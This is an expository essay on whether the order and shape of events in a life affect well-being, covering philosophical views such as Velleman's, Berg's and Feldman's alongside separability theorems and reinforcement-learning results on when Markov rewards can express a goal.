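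Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, have a more direct reply. Fred Feldman asks whether the people in the two lives notice the direction their lives are taking. If they do, and this pleases one and upsets the other, the uphill life contains more pleasure, so the totals are no longer equal. If they don't, he finds it implausible that the direction makes any difference to them. People who still prefer the uphill life may be confusing the pleasure of contemplating it with the pleasure of living it, or what makes the world better with what is good for the person.

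A defender can describe a case that Feldman leaves out. The person in the uphill life notices and enjoys its direction but gets slightly less pleasure from other things, so the totals are equal. Some people will still think her life is better, and Feldman will still disagree with them. Hersch and Weltman think their view has an advantage here because they don't have to treat the preference as a mistake. They can say people are right to want what usually comes with an upward slope.

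### Can a life be better at no particular time?

If an uphill shape is good for someone, when is it good for her? Her scores already reflect that the early years go badly and the later years go well. Velleman accepts that the extra value belongs to the life and not to any time in it. Stephen Campbell, in *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015), sees no need for such a value. He distinguishes a sense of "the shape of a life" in which shape can be good or bad for us, but at particular moments, from another in which it can't be good or bad for us at all.

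Glasgow may have less trouble with this than Velleman, because a gain happens at a time. Someone who improves between Tuesday and Wednesday might get the benefit on Wednesday. Velleman can appeal to his comparison with a society, whose unfairness we can't find in any one person's share. But the comparison helps him only partly, because a society can be unfair without that being bad for any one member, whereas lifetime well-being has to be good for the person who lives the life, and she exists only at particular times.

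Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, propose a way to assign these values to individual moments. They give each moment a score with three parts: the person's well-being at that moment considered by itself, its value in light of her past, and the value of what she expects. In their example, a Nobel Prize winner may be numb with surprise when she hears the news and rarely think about the prize afterwards, so her feelings don't explain how much it adds to her life. On their account, the prize makes her better off from the day she receives it because of the work that led to it, whether or not she thinks about that work.

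This avoids Brown's objection that later events would have to change how well off someone was earlier, because a moment's score depends on expectations, not on what happens later. A theory of well-being still has to say whether the expectations that count are the ones the person has or the ones she could reasonably have. Hersch and Weltman also claim that each moment's value is then independent of all the others, which is less clear. They reply that having a certain past is a fact about a person's present. That is true, but almost any relation between two moments can be turned into a fact about the later one in this way. A defender of redemption could likewise say that a happy marriage is better now because of the troubled years behind it.

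### Do good lives make good stories?

Some critics doubt that stories have much to do with well-being. Galen Strawson argues that not all healthy people understand their lives as stories, and says that he doesn't. This counts against the view that people need to tell themselves a story about their lives to live well. It doesn't directly count against Velleman, who thinks what matters is how the events are actually related. An effort can succeed or fail even if the person never thinks of her life as a story.

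In *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, Berg criticises the view about the events themselves. Good stories have connected events, consistent themes and efforts that lead somewhere, and many good lives lack these. She describes Sasha, who has spent years reading about Albania. When he wins a free trip to anywhere, he finds that his interest has faded and chooses Argentina. In another example, Tasha becomes the best player on her amateur bowling team, and a coach thinks she could turn professional. Turning professional would complete the story, but she would lose the job, the friends and the relaxed evenings she enjoys.

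Berg then compares three whole lives. Andy starts work on the docks, becomes president of the national longshoremen's union and helps pass a law on workers' rights. Becca, a tailor, turns down chances to expand her business because she wants time for her husband and her creative hobbies. Crystal tries a series of jobs, hobbies and relationships, enjoys most of them and never settles on a single project. Andy's life makes the best story and Crystal's has the least structure. Berg doesn't think this makes Andy's life better for him than the other two are for Becca and Crystal, since he misses much of the novelty and spontaneity that Crystal enjoys.

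Someone who thinks narrative matters could say that Crystal's life has a story too, about a woman who wanted to try everything. Berg replies with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher John Christman. If nearly any series of choices counts as a good story, we can learn little from narrative about who is better off, and we have to look at happiness or achievement instead. If only lives like Andy's count, the view implausibly ranks many good lives too low.

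An intermediate position is that a story could be one good among several, so that Crystal's variety makes up for her lack of narrative. Berg argues that defenders of narrative usually want more than this. Kauppinen, for example, thinks that someone who has studied philosophy for twelve years could rationally choose a job as a philosopher over a somewhat more satisfying life as a lifeguard, just so that the twelve years won't go to waste. But Velleman's example of the marriages requires only the modest view, since the marriages are equal in everything except their story. Berg accepts that narrative structure may be valuable for some people and that the way a life fits together matters. Her argument limits how much weight a story can have and how widely it applies.

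She also mentions Ben Bradley's suggestion that people who prefer lives with a certain shape are making an aesthetic judgment. The ratings of invented lives are some evidence against this, since the lives that students rated as better were hardly any more engaging as stories.

### Memory and anticipation

Psychologists have found several reasons why people might prefer an uphill life even if order made no difference to well-being. If one of them fully explains the preference, the fact that most people have it is poor evidence that uphill lives are better.

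Readers may imagine living the life and looking forward to what comes next. Forwards Button can expect improvement at every stage, while Backwards Button can expect only decline. But memory has the opposite effect. Suppose each stage gains a tenth of the value of the next stage from anticipation, and a tenth of the value of the previous one from memory. Anticipation then adds 5 to Forwards Button's life and 3.2 to Backwards Button's, while memory adds 3.2 and 5 respectively, so both lives total 60.2. The uphill life comes out ahead only if anticipation matters more than memory, as Loewenstein and Prelec suggested it does when they interpreted the preference for improvement. Even then, this would show only that the readers hadn't kept the totals equal, and they could still be right about the life they imagined.

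The ending may also dominate the reader's impression of a life, as it often dominates people's ratings of an experience. This is a particular problem for Fletcher, because his view gives endings about the same special importance that they have in memory. He can answer that nobody has to remember anything in his cases, since you know about both strangers' pain when you decide who gets the painkiller. But a habit of judging experiences by their endings might still influence judgments about such cases. Researchers could test part of this explanation by describing lives in reverse, starting with old age. If readers then preferred the life with the happy childhood, they would be responding to what they read last rather than to what happened last.

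Knowing what causes a judgment doesn't show that it is wrong. People may dislike decline because losses are bad for them, and loss aversion would then be how they notice this. To undermine the judgment, a critic has to show that people would make it whether or not it was true. People also tend to stand by their preference for improvement after hearing the case against it, but this supports the judgment only a little, because people can stand by a bias too.

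Velleman's marriages are the hardest cases to explain away like this. Both lives have ten bad years followed by ten good ones, so they have the same slope and the same ending, and anyone who extended the trend would extend it equally in both. If people still prefer the life in which the first marriage recovers, something else must explain the preference. It could be the value of redemption, or admiration for a couple who didn't give up.

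## Which of these values a sum over time can represent

A theorem associated with the economists Gérard Debreu, W. M. Gorman and Tjalling Koopmans identifies the rankings that fit a sum in which the value of each period depends only on what happens in that period. It helps determine whether such a sum can include the value of redemption, if redemption makes the second of Velleman's marriages better, and whether it can account for improvement, even spreading and the peak-end rule.

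### When a ranking fits a sum

Suppose someone ranks all possible sequences of scores for n periods. Her ranking fits a sum if we can find functions v₁ to vₙ, one for each period, such that she always prefers the sequence with the higher value of

V = v₁(u₁) + v₂(u₂) + … + vₙ(uₙ)

The theorem assumes that she can compare any two sequences, that her preferences are transitive and continuous (a small enough change in the scores never reverses a strict preference), and that at least three periods matter to her. Under these assumptions, her ranking can be represented by a sum if and only if it is separable. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) states both directions of this result and allows each "period" to be a group of goods.

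A sum can represent someone's values only if separability holds for groups of periods as well as for single ones. The textbook chapter *Separability* calls the condition for single periods weak separability and the condition for groups strong separability. Someone who always wants every day to go better satisfies the weak condition but can still fail the strong one. Suppose a milder version of the person who hates drops subtracts only half of the largest drop from the total. Improving any one day always raises her value, because the largest drop can't grow by more than the total does. But her ranking of the first two days depends on the third. She prefers (1, 3, 2) to (3, 1, 2), by 5.5 to 5, but prefers (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0), by 3 to 2.5.

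The functions don't have to be proportional to the scores, so the theorem covers more than weighted sums. If each day is worth the square root of its score, (5, 5, 5) is worth 6.71 and (3, 5, 7) is worth 6.61, although both total 15. A preference for steady levels can therefore be separable, though a stronger one may not be. *Separability* gives an example about four friends that works equally well for days. Someone prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8) because it is more equal, and prefers (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2) for the same reason. Whether she wants a 2 or an 8 in the last place depends on the other places, which violates even weak separability.

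A sum must be separable, since any period that two sequences share cancels out. To go the other way, from a separable ranking to a sum, we have to construct the functions from the ranking, which we can do by using one day to measure another. We keep the third day fixed and use the step from 0 to 1 on the second day as the unit. We then find the first-day score a that makes (a, 0) exactly as good as (0, 1), and the score b that makes (b, 0) exactly as good as (a, 1). The steps from 0 to a and from a to b are each worth one unit, so a gets a value of 1 and b a value of 2.

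Separability guarantees that these marks stay in place when the third day changes. We can mark off the other days in the same way, check them against each other, and use shorter and shorter rulers to fill in the gaps. The value of a sequence is then the number of ruler lengths it contains. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) formalises a related theorem so that a computer can check it. It lists much the same stages and calls a series of equal steps a standard sequence.

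With only two periods, we have no third day to check the marks against, and separability isn't enough. Suppose someone scores two days by adding their total to the lower of the two scores. She always wants either day to be better, so her ranking is separable. She gives (0, 3) and (1, 1) the same value, 3, and she gives (1, 5) and (2, 3) the same value, 7. If her ranking fitted a sum, then

v₁(0) + v₂(3) = v₁(1) + v₂(1)

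v₁(1) + v₂(5) = v₁(2) + v₂(3)

Adding these equations and cancelling what appears on both sides gives v₁(0) + v₂(5) = v₁(2) + v₂(1). But she gives (0, 5) a value of 5 and (2, 1) a value of 4, so no sum over time can represent her values.

With two periods, we therefore need another assumption, the hexagon condition, to rule out such cases. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) points out that with three periods this condition follows from separability. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013, first published 1960) relies on a geometrical result about three families of parallel lines. If we plot the first day across the page and the second day up it, two of the families are the vertical and horizontal lines, and the third is the curves that join equally good pairs of days. The ranking fits a sum if we can stretch the axes until those curves become straight and parallel.

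### Why one uphill-downhill pair can't test this

Time weights can fit a single choice between (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), whichever sequence the person prefers. The same is true of a choice between Velleman's uphill and downhill lives. To test separability, we need to know whether her preference between the two sequences would stay the same if their shared middle day changed in both.

More pairs of this kind may not help. A person whose weights rise over time prefers every rising sequence to its reverse, so she could answer many such questions without violating separability. The smallest useful test uses two pairs of sequences. The sequences within each pair have the same outcome in one period, and only that shared outcome changes between the pairs, as in the four dinner schedules with and without the lobster.

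### Three levels of departure from a plain sum

A sum over time can represent some of these values by weighting years according to when they occur. These values include a bonus for ending higher than one started, Slote's extra weight for the prime of life, and any rule that counts later years for more. Such a sum can also put extra weight on the ending if we know how long the life lasts, but not if the length can vary, because a year's weight then depends on whether another year follows.

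At the next level, the value depends only on momentary well-being, but periods interact. Even spreading is one example, because the lobster dinner changes which earlier schedule is more even. The peak-end rule is another. Suppose two patients are observed for three minutes and have the same pain level in the middle minute. If that minute is painless, the rule gives (8, 0, 2) a score of 5 and (5, 0, 4) a score of 4.5, so the second patient has the milder experience. If the middle minute is an 8, the scores are 5 and 6, so the first patient has the milder experience. No sum with one function per minute can reproduce both rankings.

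Ranking lives by their average differs from ranking them by their total only when the lives vary in length. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, gives a person who isn't alive at some time a special mark in place of a number, which lets us compare lives of different lengths period by period. By the average, an extra year at 6 is better than the mark after thirty years at 4, but worse than the mark after thirty years at 9. Whether the extra year is an improvement depends on the other years, so separability fails.

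The value of a week may depend only on that week and the one before, for example if people adapt to last week's level. Total value is then a sum with one term for each neighbouring pair of weeks, and the first and third weeks are separable as long as the second stays fixed. This condition is weaker than full separability, but it still rules out the switch in the five-weekend version of the lobster question.

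The remaining values aren't functions of momentary well-being at all. The main example is Velleman's two marriages, which both score (2, 8). If we accept those scores, this one pair of marriages is enough to show the point. Jose, the jailed activist, is another example if we think that recognition after his death made his life better.

In the marriages, each year of one life matches the same year of the other. *Well-Being and Time* also describes uphill and downhill lives as matching moment for moment, but there Velleman matches the childhood of one life with the retirement of the other, so a rule that takes account of dates can tell those lives apart.

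A value's level also depends on what we choose to score. *Separability* suggests that if someone's preferences over a list of attributes aren't separable, the list omits something she fundamentally cares about. Scoring restaurant meals by enjoyment repairs this kind of omission. If Dorsey is right that the marriages really score (2, 8) and (4, 9), a plain sum ranks them correctly. But how far can we revise scores this way before they stop measuring anything?

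### Turning any value into a sum

We can take it as far as we like. Choose any rule that gives a number to every finite trajectory, including unfinished ones. Then reward each step with the value after it minus the value before it:

rₜ = V(first t steps) − V(first t − 1 steps)

If the value before the first step is zero, the rewards add up to the value of the whole trajectory, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, use this construction to let ordinary learning programs pursue goals that aren't sums of the original rewards.

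The peak-end rule scores the pains (8, 8, 5) at 8 after one minute, 8 after two and 6.5 after three, so the steps contribute 8, 0 and −1.5. Higher scores mean a worse experience, so the corresponding rewards are −8, 0 and +1.5. The second minute gets no penalty, although it hurts as much as the first, and the third gets a positive reward, although the patient is still in pain.

If the same pains come in the order (5, 8, 8), the steps contribute 5, 3 and 0. So a minute of pain at 8 can count as 8, 3 or 0, depending on what came before it. A plain average also depends on what came before, since (8, 8, 5) gives steps of 8, 0 and −1.

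The construction also works for values that momentary well-being doesn't determine, as long as the trajectory records enough about what happened. If the marriage that matures is worth 2 after its troubled decade and 13 after the happy one, the second decade contributes 11, which includes all the value of the redemption. Rewards the person has already received never change. For Jose, the trajectory would have to continue after his death so that a later step could include his recognition.

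### What the rewards have to remember

These rewards depend on history. State augmentation can make them Markov, but how much of the past the state must record varies a great deal:

| Value of the whole | What the state must record about the past |
|---|---|
| Sum with time weights | The date |
| Peak and end | The highest level so far and the latest one |
| Average | The total and the number of periods |
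| Highest level minus lowest | The highest and lowest so far |
| Total adjusted for even spreading | In general, the running total after every period |
| Redemption | What past events were and how they bear on the present |

For the peak-end rule, the state needs the highest pain so far, to check whether a new moment is worse, and the latest pain, because the rule no longer counts it as the end once another minute begins and its share must be subtracted. For an average, the state needs the total and the number of periods, because the new average is the old total plus the new score, divided by the old number of periods plus one. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists similar summaries for other measures, such as the variance, which needs the number of periods, the total and the total of the squares.

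The best choice can depend on earlier rewards. Nägele and colleagues give an example in which the goal is to make a program's worst reward as high as possible. The program's first reward is 1 or −1, with equal chances. It can then take a sure 0 or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of 1 and a 10 percent chance of −2. After a 1, the gamble is better, because the expected value of the worse reward is 0.7, compared with 0 for the sure option. After a −1, the sure option is better, because the gamble can't raise the worst reward above −1 and could lower it to −2. A program that remembers its first reward gets an average worst reward of −0.15. An earlier method that left out this memory always took the sure option and averaged −0.5.

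In another experiment, Nägele and colleagues trained programs to land a simulated spacecraft without letting it go too fast. They penalized one program for the spacecraft's highest speed, which the program had to store, and another at each step for the square of the spacecraft's current speed. The first consistently achieved a better trade-off between a low top speed and a good landing. So a penalty that depends on each step alone can be a poor substitute for a value that depends on the peak.

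A preference for even spreading needs much more memory. The person who valued (1, 0, 2) at 2.8 and (0, 1, 2) at 2.6 would, by the same formula, value the first two weekends as a whole sequence at 0.8 in the first schedule and 0.9 in the second. The lobster dinner on the third weekend therefore adds 2.0 to the first schedule and 1.7 to the second, although both had the same total before it.

The new dinner changes the even spread for every earlier weekend. To work out how much the unevenness changes, we generally need all the earlier running totals, and there is one more of them every week. If we knew the final total and the number of weekends from the start, the even spread would not change, and we would need only the date and the latest running total. This is the case when someone is only choosing the order of a fixed list of things.

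A state can always store the entire list of past rewards, so the construction is possible even when no short summary exists. But Nägele and colleagues point out that such a state keeps growing, which makes it impractical for learning. They work out when a summary of fixed size is enough.

Even the full list of past well-being scores isn't enough to represent the value of redemption, because the two marriages have the same list. The state has to include whom the person was with during the bad years, what she was trying to achieve and whether her efforts led to the present success. A single fact may be enough for one example, such as whether her husband is the man she struggled to stay with, but in general it's hard to say which facts we can discard. On Kauppinen's account, a goal someone adopts at fifty can give value to something she did at twenty, even if there was no reason to record it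 at the time.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) calls such a summary a hidden state, which may represent either a fact about the world that the ordinary state leaves out or a change in the person judging the trajectory, whose reaction to each new event depends on what she has already seen. For the peak-end rule, the running maximum could be a record of what an observer remembers. A philosopher who thinks redemption makes a life better needs the summary to depend on facts about the life, whether or not an observer remembers them.

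### What is left of the claim that value is additive

If rewards may depend on history, any rule that assigns a number to each finite trajectory can be written as a sum of rewards, even a rule that favors misery or counts only one arbitrary day of a life. Requiring the value of a trajectory to be such a sum therefore rules out almost nothing. It excludes only rankings that no numbers can represent. An example, if scores can take any value on a continuous scale, is ranking two lives by their last days and using their totals only when the last days are equal.

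The substantive claim is that the value of each step depends only on what happens in that step. With three or more periods and the other conditions of the theorem, this is equivalent to separability, and the lobster dinners can count as evidence against it. *Separability* notes that when such a sum exists and the options are rich enough, it is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero, so we can learn from someone's choices how much a better Monday is worth to her compared with a better Tuesday.

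History-dependent rewards are not unique in this way. The peak-end score of 6.5 could be divided into rewards of 8, 0 and −1.5, or of 0, 0 and 6.5 if we count everything at the end. Both sum to 6.5, so no choice between whole experiences could distinguish them.

Broome calls this kind of division the dispersion of value. If biodiversity is valuable, he says, a theorist could divide its value into shares, give one to each person and call it part of that person's well-being. But she would have to know the total first, so the shares couldn't help her find it. Dispersion is useful only if we have an independent reason to think each share belongs to the person we assign it to. Broome thinks he has one for equality, because unequal treatment can be unfair to particular people and so bad for them.

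We can apply the same test to moments. We have no independent reason to think that a minute of pain at 5 was good for the patient by 1.5 units, so the sum of her peak-end rewards doesn't measure how well off she was from minute to minute. Dorsey has a better case with his trophy winner, because many people would agree that an earned trophy is better at the time even if they had never thought about how to value a whole life. It is much less clear whether the same is true of a quarrel in a marriage that later recovers.

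So showing that a sum is possible doesn't help Dorsey against Velleman. Velleman could accept the difference construction as arithmetic and still deny that 11 measures how well off you are in the second decade. The construction also doesn't settle whether later events change the value of earlier moments, since the total is 13 whichever decade gets the extra 3. The answer depends on what makes a moment good for someone.

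Even a plausible way of dividing value among times can give the wrong total. Broome compares two populations in which two people are alive at any time and everyone is equally well off. In the first, everybody lives for two years. In the second, three quarters of the people live for one year and the rest for three. He thinks the first is better if longevity matters, because the same amount of living goes to fewer people, who live longer on average. Suppose we account for longevity by adding the length of each person's life to her well-being at every time. The two people alive at any time then add 2 + 2 in the first population and 1 + 3 in the second. The totals are equal because people with longer lives are present at more times, so we count their longevity more often.

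We could avoid the tie by subtracting 1 divided by the length of the person's life from each year. The deductions at any time are then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in the first population and 1 + 1/3 in the second, so the first ranks higher. But the only reason to choose this formula is that it gives the answer we wanted. It amounts to subtracting 1 for every life, and nobody would have found that deduction by looking at how a person was doing on a particular day.

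We can instead leave the scores alone and change how we combine them, which is closer to what Velleman and Brown recommend. Tang and colleagues do this for learning programs. They observe that rewards often have their own meaning in a task, and that redesigning them is difficult and often requires a larger state. Their programs keep the original rewards and learn to predict the quantities the new rule uses. If the goal is a high average, for example, they predict the total and number of the rewards still to come.

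However, these predictions cover only the future. Suppose someone has had two years at 2 and can now have either one more year at 8 or five more at 7. If she maximizes the average of the years ahead, she should take the single year. But her whole life would then average 4, compared with about 5.6 if she took the five years. To choose the life with the higher average, she has to take into account the two years she has already lived.

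## What has been proved about reward functions

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards, each a single number. If rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far, the hypothesis excludes very little, since we can write almost any value as the sum of its changes from one step to the next. It is much more restrictive if the rewards must be Markov, and most of the theorems concern that version.

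A learning program usually can't be sure what its actions will lead to. It follows a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the same policy can produce different trajectories. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, which is the average of the trajectories' total rewards, weighted by how likely each trajectory is.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

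In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to specify what a learning program should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One counterexample serves for all three. It has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take each action exactly once. Suppose Bob books her dinners for Friday and Saturday, and she wants one Italian and one Thai dinner, in either order. The reward for a booking can depend on the evening and the restaurant, but not on the other booking. Write I₁ and T₁ for the rewards for Italian and Thai on Friday, and I₂ and T₂ for Saturday. The four plans then score:

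- Italian, then Thai: I₁ + T₂
- Thai, then Italian: T₁ + I₂
- Italian twice: I₁ + I₂
- Thai twice: T₁ + T₂

The two varied plans together score I₁ + T₁ + I₂ + T₂, and so do the two repetitive ones. So no choice of rewards can make each varied plan score higher than each repetitive one, because the varied plans would then have the higher combined score. Discounting Saturday doesn't help, because it shrinks I₂ and T₂ equally in both pairs.

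Alice's preferences are not separable, since the restaurant she wants on Saturday depends on where she ate on Friday. If Saturday's state includes Friday's restaurant, Bob can get a reward for choosing a different one. Alice wants variety and doesn't mind which dinner comes first. If she only wanted the Thai dinner to come second, a higher reward for Thai on Saturday would be enough.

The answer can also depend on how strictly we interpret the task. Suppose Alice objects only to eating Thai twice. If Italian earns a reward of 1 and Thai earns 0, the three acceptable plans total 2, 1 and 1, and all of them beat Thai twice, which totals 0. But if she wants the acceptable plans to be equally good, Italian and Thai must earn the same reward as each other on each evening, and then Thai twice scores as high as the other plans.

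Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It first computes how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight if there is discounting. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these counts, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then finds the rewards that make the smallest margin between such policies as large as possible. If the largest possible margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

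In the dinner example, suppose both varied plans score g and both repetitive plans score at most g − ε, where ε is the margin. The two pairs have the same total score, so 2g is at most 2g − 2ε, and ε can't be positive.

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. Any worse policy can be turned into the best one through a series of single-action improvements, and that series must include one of these single-action variants.

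The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task, but the task can be very large. If Bob chooses between two restaurants on each of 30 evenings, there are over a billion trajectories, and Alice would have to rank them. The algorithm also relies on being able to use any number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in a version where every reward must be 0 or 1, so there is probably no fast method for that version.

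To see how common the problem is, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Most of the environments had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share that did have one was smaller when the acceptable policies had to be equally good, and it fell as those policies became less alike. People's goals aren't random sets of policies, though, so these results don't show how often people's actual goals lack a suitable Markov reward.

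### Five conditions for a Markov reward

Abel and colleagues showed that some goals don't fit a Markov reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which ones do. They start with a person's preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their five conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used as a foundation for expected utility:

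- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, and the same is true for any other odds.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

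Someone who satisfies all four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility assigned to whole histories. The axioms don't imply that this utility is a sum over time. For example, a patient who ranks medical procedures by their expected peak-end rating satisfies all four, though this rating is not a sum over time. Independence is like separability, but it applies to outcomes that exclude each other, whereas separability applies to successive periods of a person's life.

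The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, restricts how utility builds up over time. Let t be a single step, and write t·A for the gamble A with t added at the beginning. The axiom states that for each step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A

The fractions are probabilities, and ~ means "is exactly as good as". If γ(t) is 1, both sides are coin flips. One is between t·A and B, and the other is between t·B and A, so the axiom means that she doesn't care which of the two gambles has the extra step. In terms of utility, the axiom is easier to read:

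u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same first step to both options may shrink the difference between them, but by a factor that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they fit a Markov reward r with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. This formula covers plain and discounted sums and allows the discount to vary from step to step.

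### Which preferences about order break the fifth axiom

The peak-end rule violates the axiom. Suppose a patient wants the lowest possible rating and must choose between pains of (6, 3) and pains of (4, 4). The ratings are 4.5 and 4, so she prefers (4, 4). Now add a minute of pain at 8 to the beginning of both. The rule gives (8, 6, 3) a rating of 5.5 and (8, 4, 4) a rating of 6, so she prefers the one that ends in (6, 3). The peak is now 8 in both cases, so the ratings differ only because of the endings. Utility here is the rating with its sign changed, so the difference in utility between the first option and the second goes from −0.5 to 0.5. The factor γ(t) would have to be −1, which the axiom doesn't allow.

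Preferring a rising sequence to a falling one doesn't by itself violate the axiom. Suppose each day's reward is its score, and the discount γ(t) is 1 after a day scored 1 and 0.5 after a day scored 3. Then (1, 3) is worth 1 + 3 = 4 and (3, 1) is worth 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. A Markov reward with this discount therefore fits the preference, although it's odd for a good day to halve the value of everything after it.

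Some additive objectives do break the fifth axiom. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the first, second and third days, (7, 0) is worth 7 and (0, 4) is worth 8. If we put a day at 0 before each of them, (0, 7, 0) is worth 14 and (0, 0, 4) is worth 12. The ranking flips because moving everything a day later doesn't multiply all the weights by the same factor. Koopmans's stationarity condition also rules out this preference. But the preference is still separable, and it fits a Markov reward if the state includes the date. So preferences that violate the fifth axiom may still fit a sum over time.

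Weights that grow by 10 percent a day never cause such a flip. They violate the axiom only because it requires γ(t) to be at most 1. Bowling and colleagues show that without this limit, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to a simpler one from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Under that simpler axiom, adding the same first step to two options never changes which is better.

The dinner example also violates the fifth axiom. Whichever restaurant Alice prefers for a single dinner, an earlier dinner there would reverse her preference. Abel and colleagues give a different kind of counterexample, where two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, and Alice accepts just one of them. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case from the start because the two policies lead to the same histories.

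### What the history can and can't repair

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough, because differences in utility can serve as the rewards. Bowling and colleagues warn that such rewards generally require a complete memory of that history, which a program with limited resources may not have.

Often we don't need the complete history. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between goals that Bob could evaluate using his own observations and goals that belong to a designer, who may observe more than he does. A designer who wants a low peak-end rating could record the worst pain so far and use it to calculate the rewards. The pains (6, 3) after an 8 would then have a different record from the same pains at the start of a procedure, so they would no longer count as the same sequence. Since not every record can follow every other, Bowling and colleagues suggest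 a version of the fifth axiom that applies only to combinations that could occur.

Adding memory to a reward function doesn't let it express preferences that violate any of the first four axioms. Consider someone who wants the highest expected total well-being, provided that the chance of her life ending in decline is no more than 10 percent. Plan A has an expected total of 10 and a 5 percent chance of decline, and plan B has an expected total of 12 and a 15 percent chance. She chooses A, because B exceeds her limit. Suppose instead that a coin flip will decide whether she follows the plan she chooses or a third plan that never ends in decline. Her chance of decline is now 2.5 percent with A and 7.5 percent with B. Both are within her limit, so she switches to B for its higher total, which violates independence. No reward for individual trajectories can express her goal, however much of the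 past it uses, because her limit applies to the probability of a bad ending and not to any one life.

The theorem also assumes that a person has settled preferences. Bowling and colleagues respond to psychological evidence against the axioms by distinguishing how people behave from what their goals are. This response is reasonable for the students who moved the French dinner when the question mentioned another evening at home, since they seem to have had no fixed ranking for a reward to express. It is less convincing for people who stand by a preference after thinking about it. Completeness is also a strong requirement for judgments about whole lives. Someone who can't decide whether Andy the union leader or Crystal with her many hobbies has the better life may have no view, which isn't the same as thinking their lives are equally good.

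### Several goals, risk and what might have been

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, want a reward to rank all policies correctly. If Alice only wanted one policy to rank highest, and that policy took a fixed action in each state, she could reward Bob for each action that follows it. But learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the others.

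Their first result is that a single Markov reward can express a combination of several goals, each with its own Markov reward, only if the combination ranks policies by a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose the goals are a high total and a life that ends better than it began, and the state includes the date. The total plus a bonus for improvement is a weighted sum, so a Markov reward can express it. But if improvement only breaks ties between policies with the same expected total, no Markov reward can express the ranking, apart from trivial cases. The same is true of raising whichever goal is doing worst, or pursuing one goal only after another has reached a minimum level. Including the history in the state doesn't help, because the theorem holds whatever information the states contain.

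Skalse and Abate also consider people who are averse to risk. Someone might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has an expected total of 5.5. One natural way to represent this is to rank policies by the expected square root of the total. In general, a Markov reward can't express a curved function of another reward's total. It can express this one if the state includes the running total, because the reward can then be the change in that total's square root. People with this preference don't have to care about order, because rearranging the days doesn't change the total.

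Skalse and Abate call a goal modal if it depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. In their example, Bob must always be able to return to the starting point, even if he never does. They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such goals. Some accounts of redemption seem partly modal. Portmore thinks an Olympic medal is worth more to Greg than to Fred because Greg could have been with his family and wanted to be. A list of everything Greg did wouldn't show what he gave up.

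### Replacing the sum

Tang and colleagues' method of replacing the sum works for rules that we can calculate backwards from the last reward. For a discounted sum, the value of a state is the present reward plus δ times the value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, which most learning programs use in some form. For a discounted maximum, the value is the larger of the present reward and δ times the value of the next state.

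The table applies several of these rules to a rising and a falling sequence, with δ = 0.9 where there is discounting. The last column shows how many numbers the calculation has to carry from one step to the next:

| Rule | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 1) | Numbers carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 5.23 | 5.61 | 1 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest minus lowest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 1 |
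| Discounted maximum | 2.43 | 3 | 1 |
| Discounted minimum | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

Without discounting, order doesn't affect the result of any rule in the table. The discounted maximum favours an early peak. The discounted minimum favours the rising sequence, but only because discounting makes a low score at the end even lower. If the scores were negative, discounting would bring later ones closer to zero, so a bad day would do less harm at the end than at the beginning.

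The peak-end rule would also fit this method. A program working backwards would need to store only two numbers, the last level and the highest level found so far. The method doesn't make preferences for even spreading or for redemption any easier to summarise.

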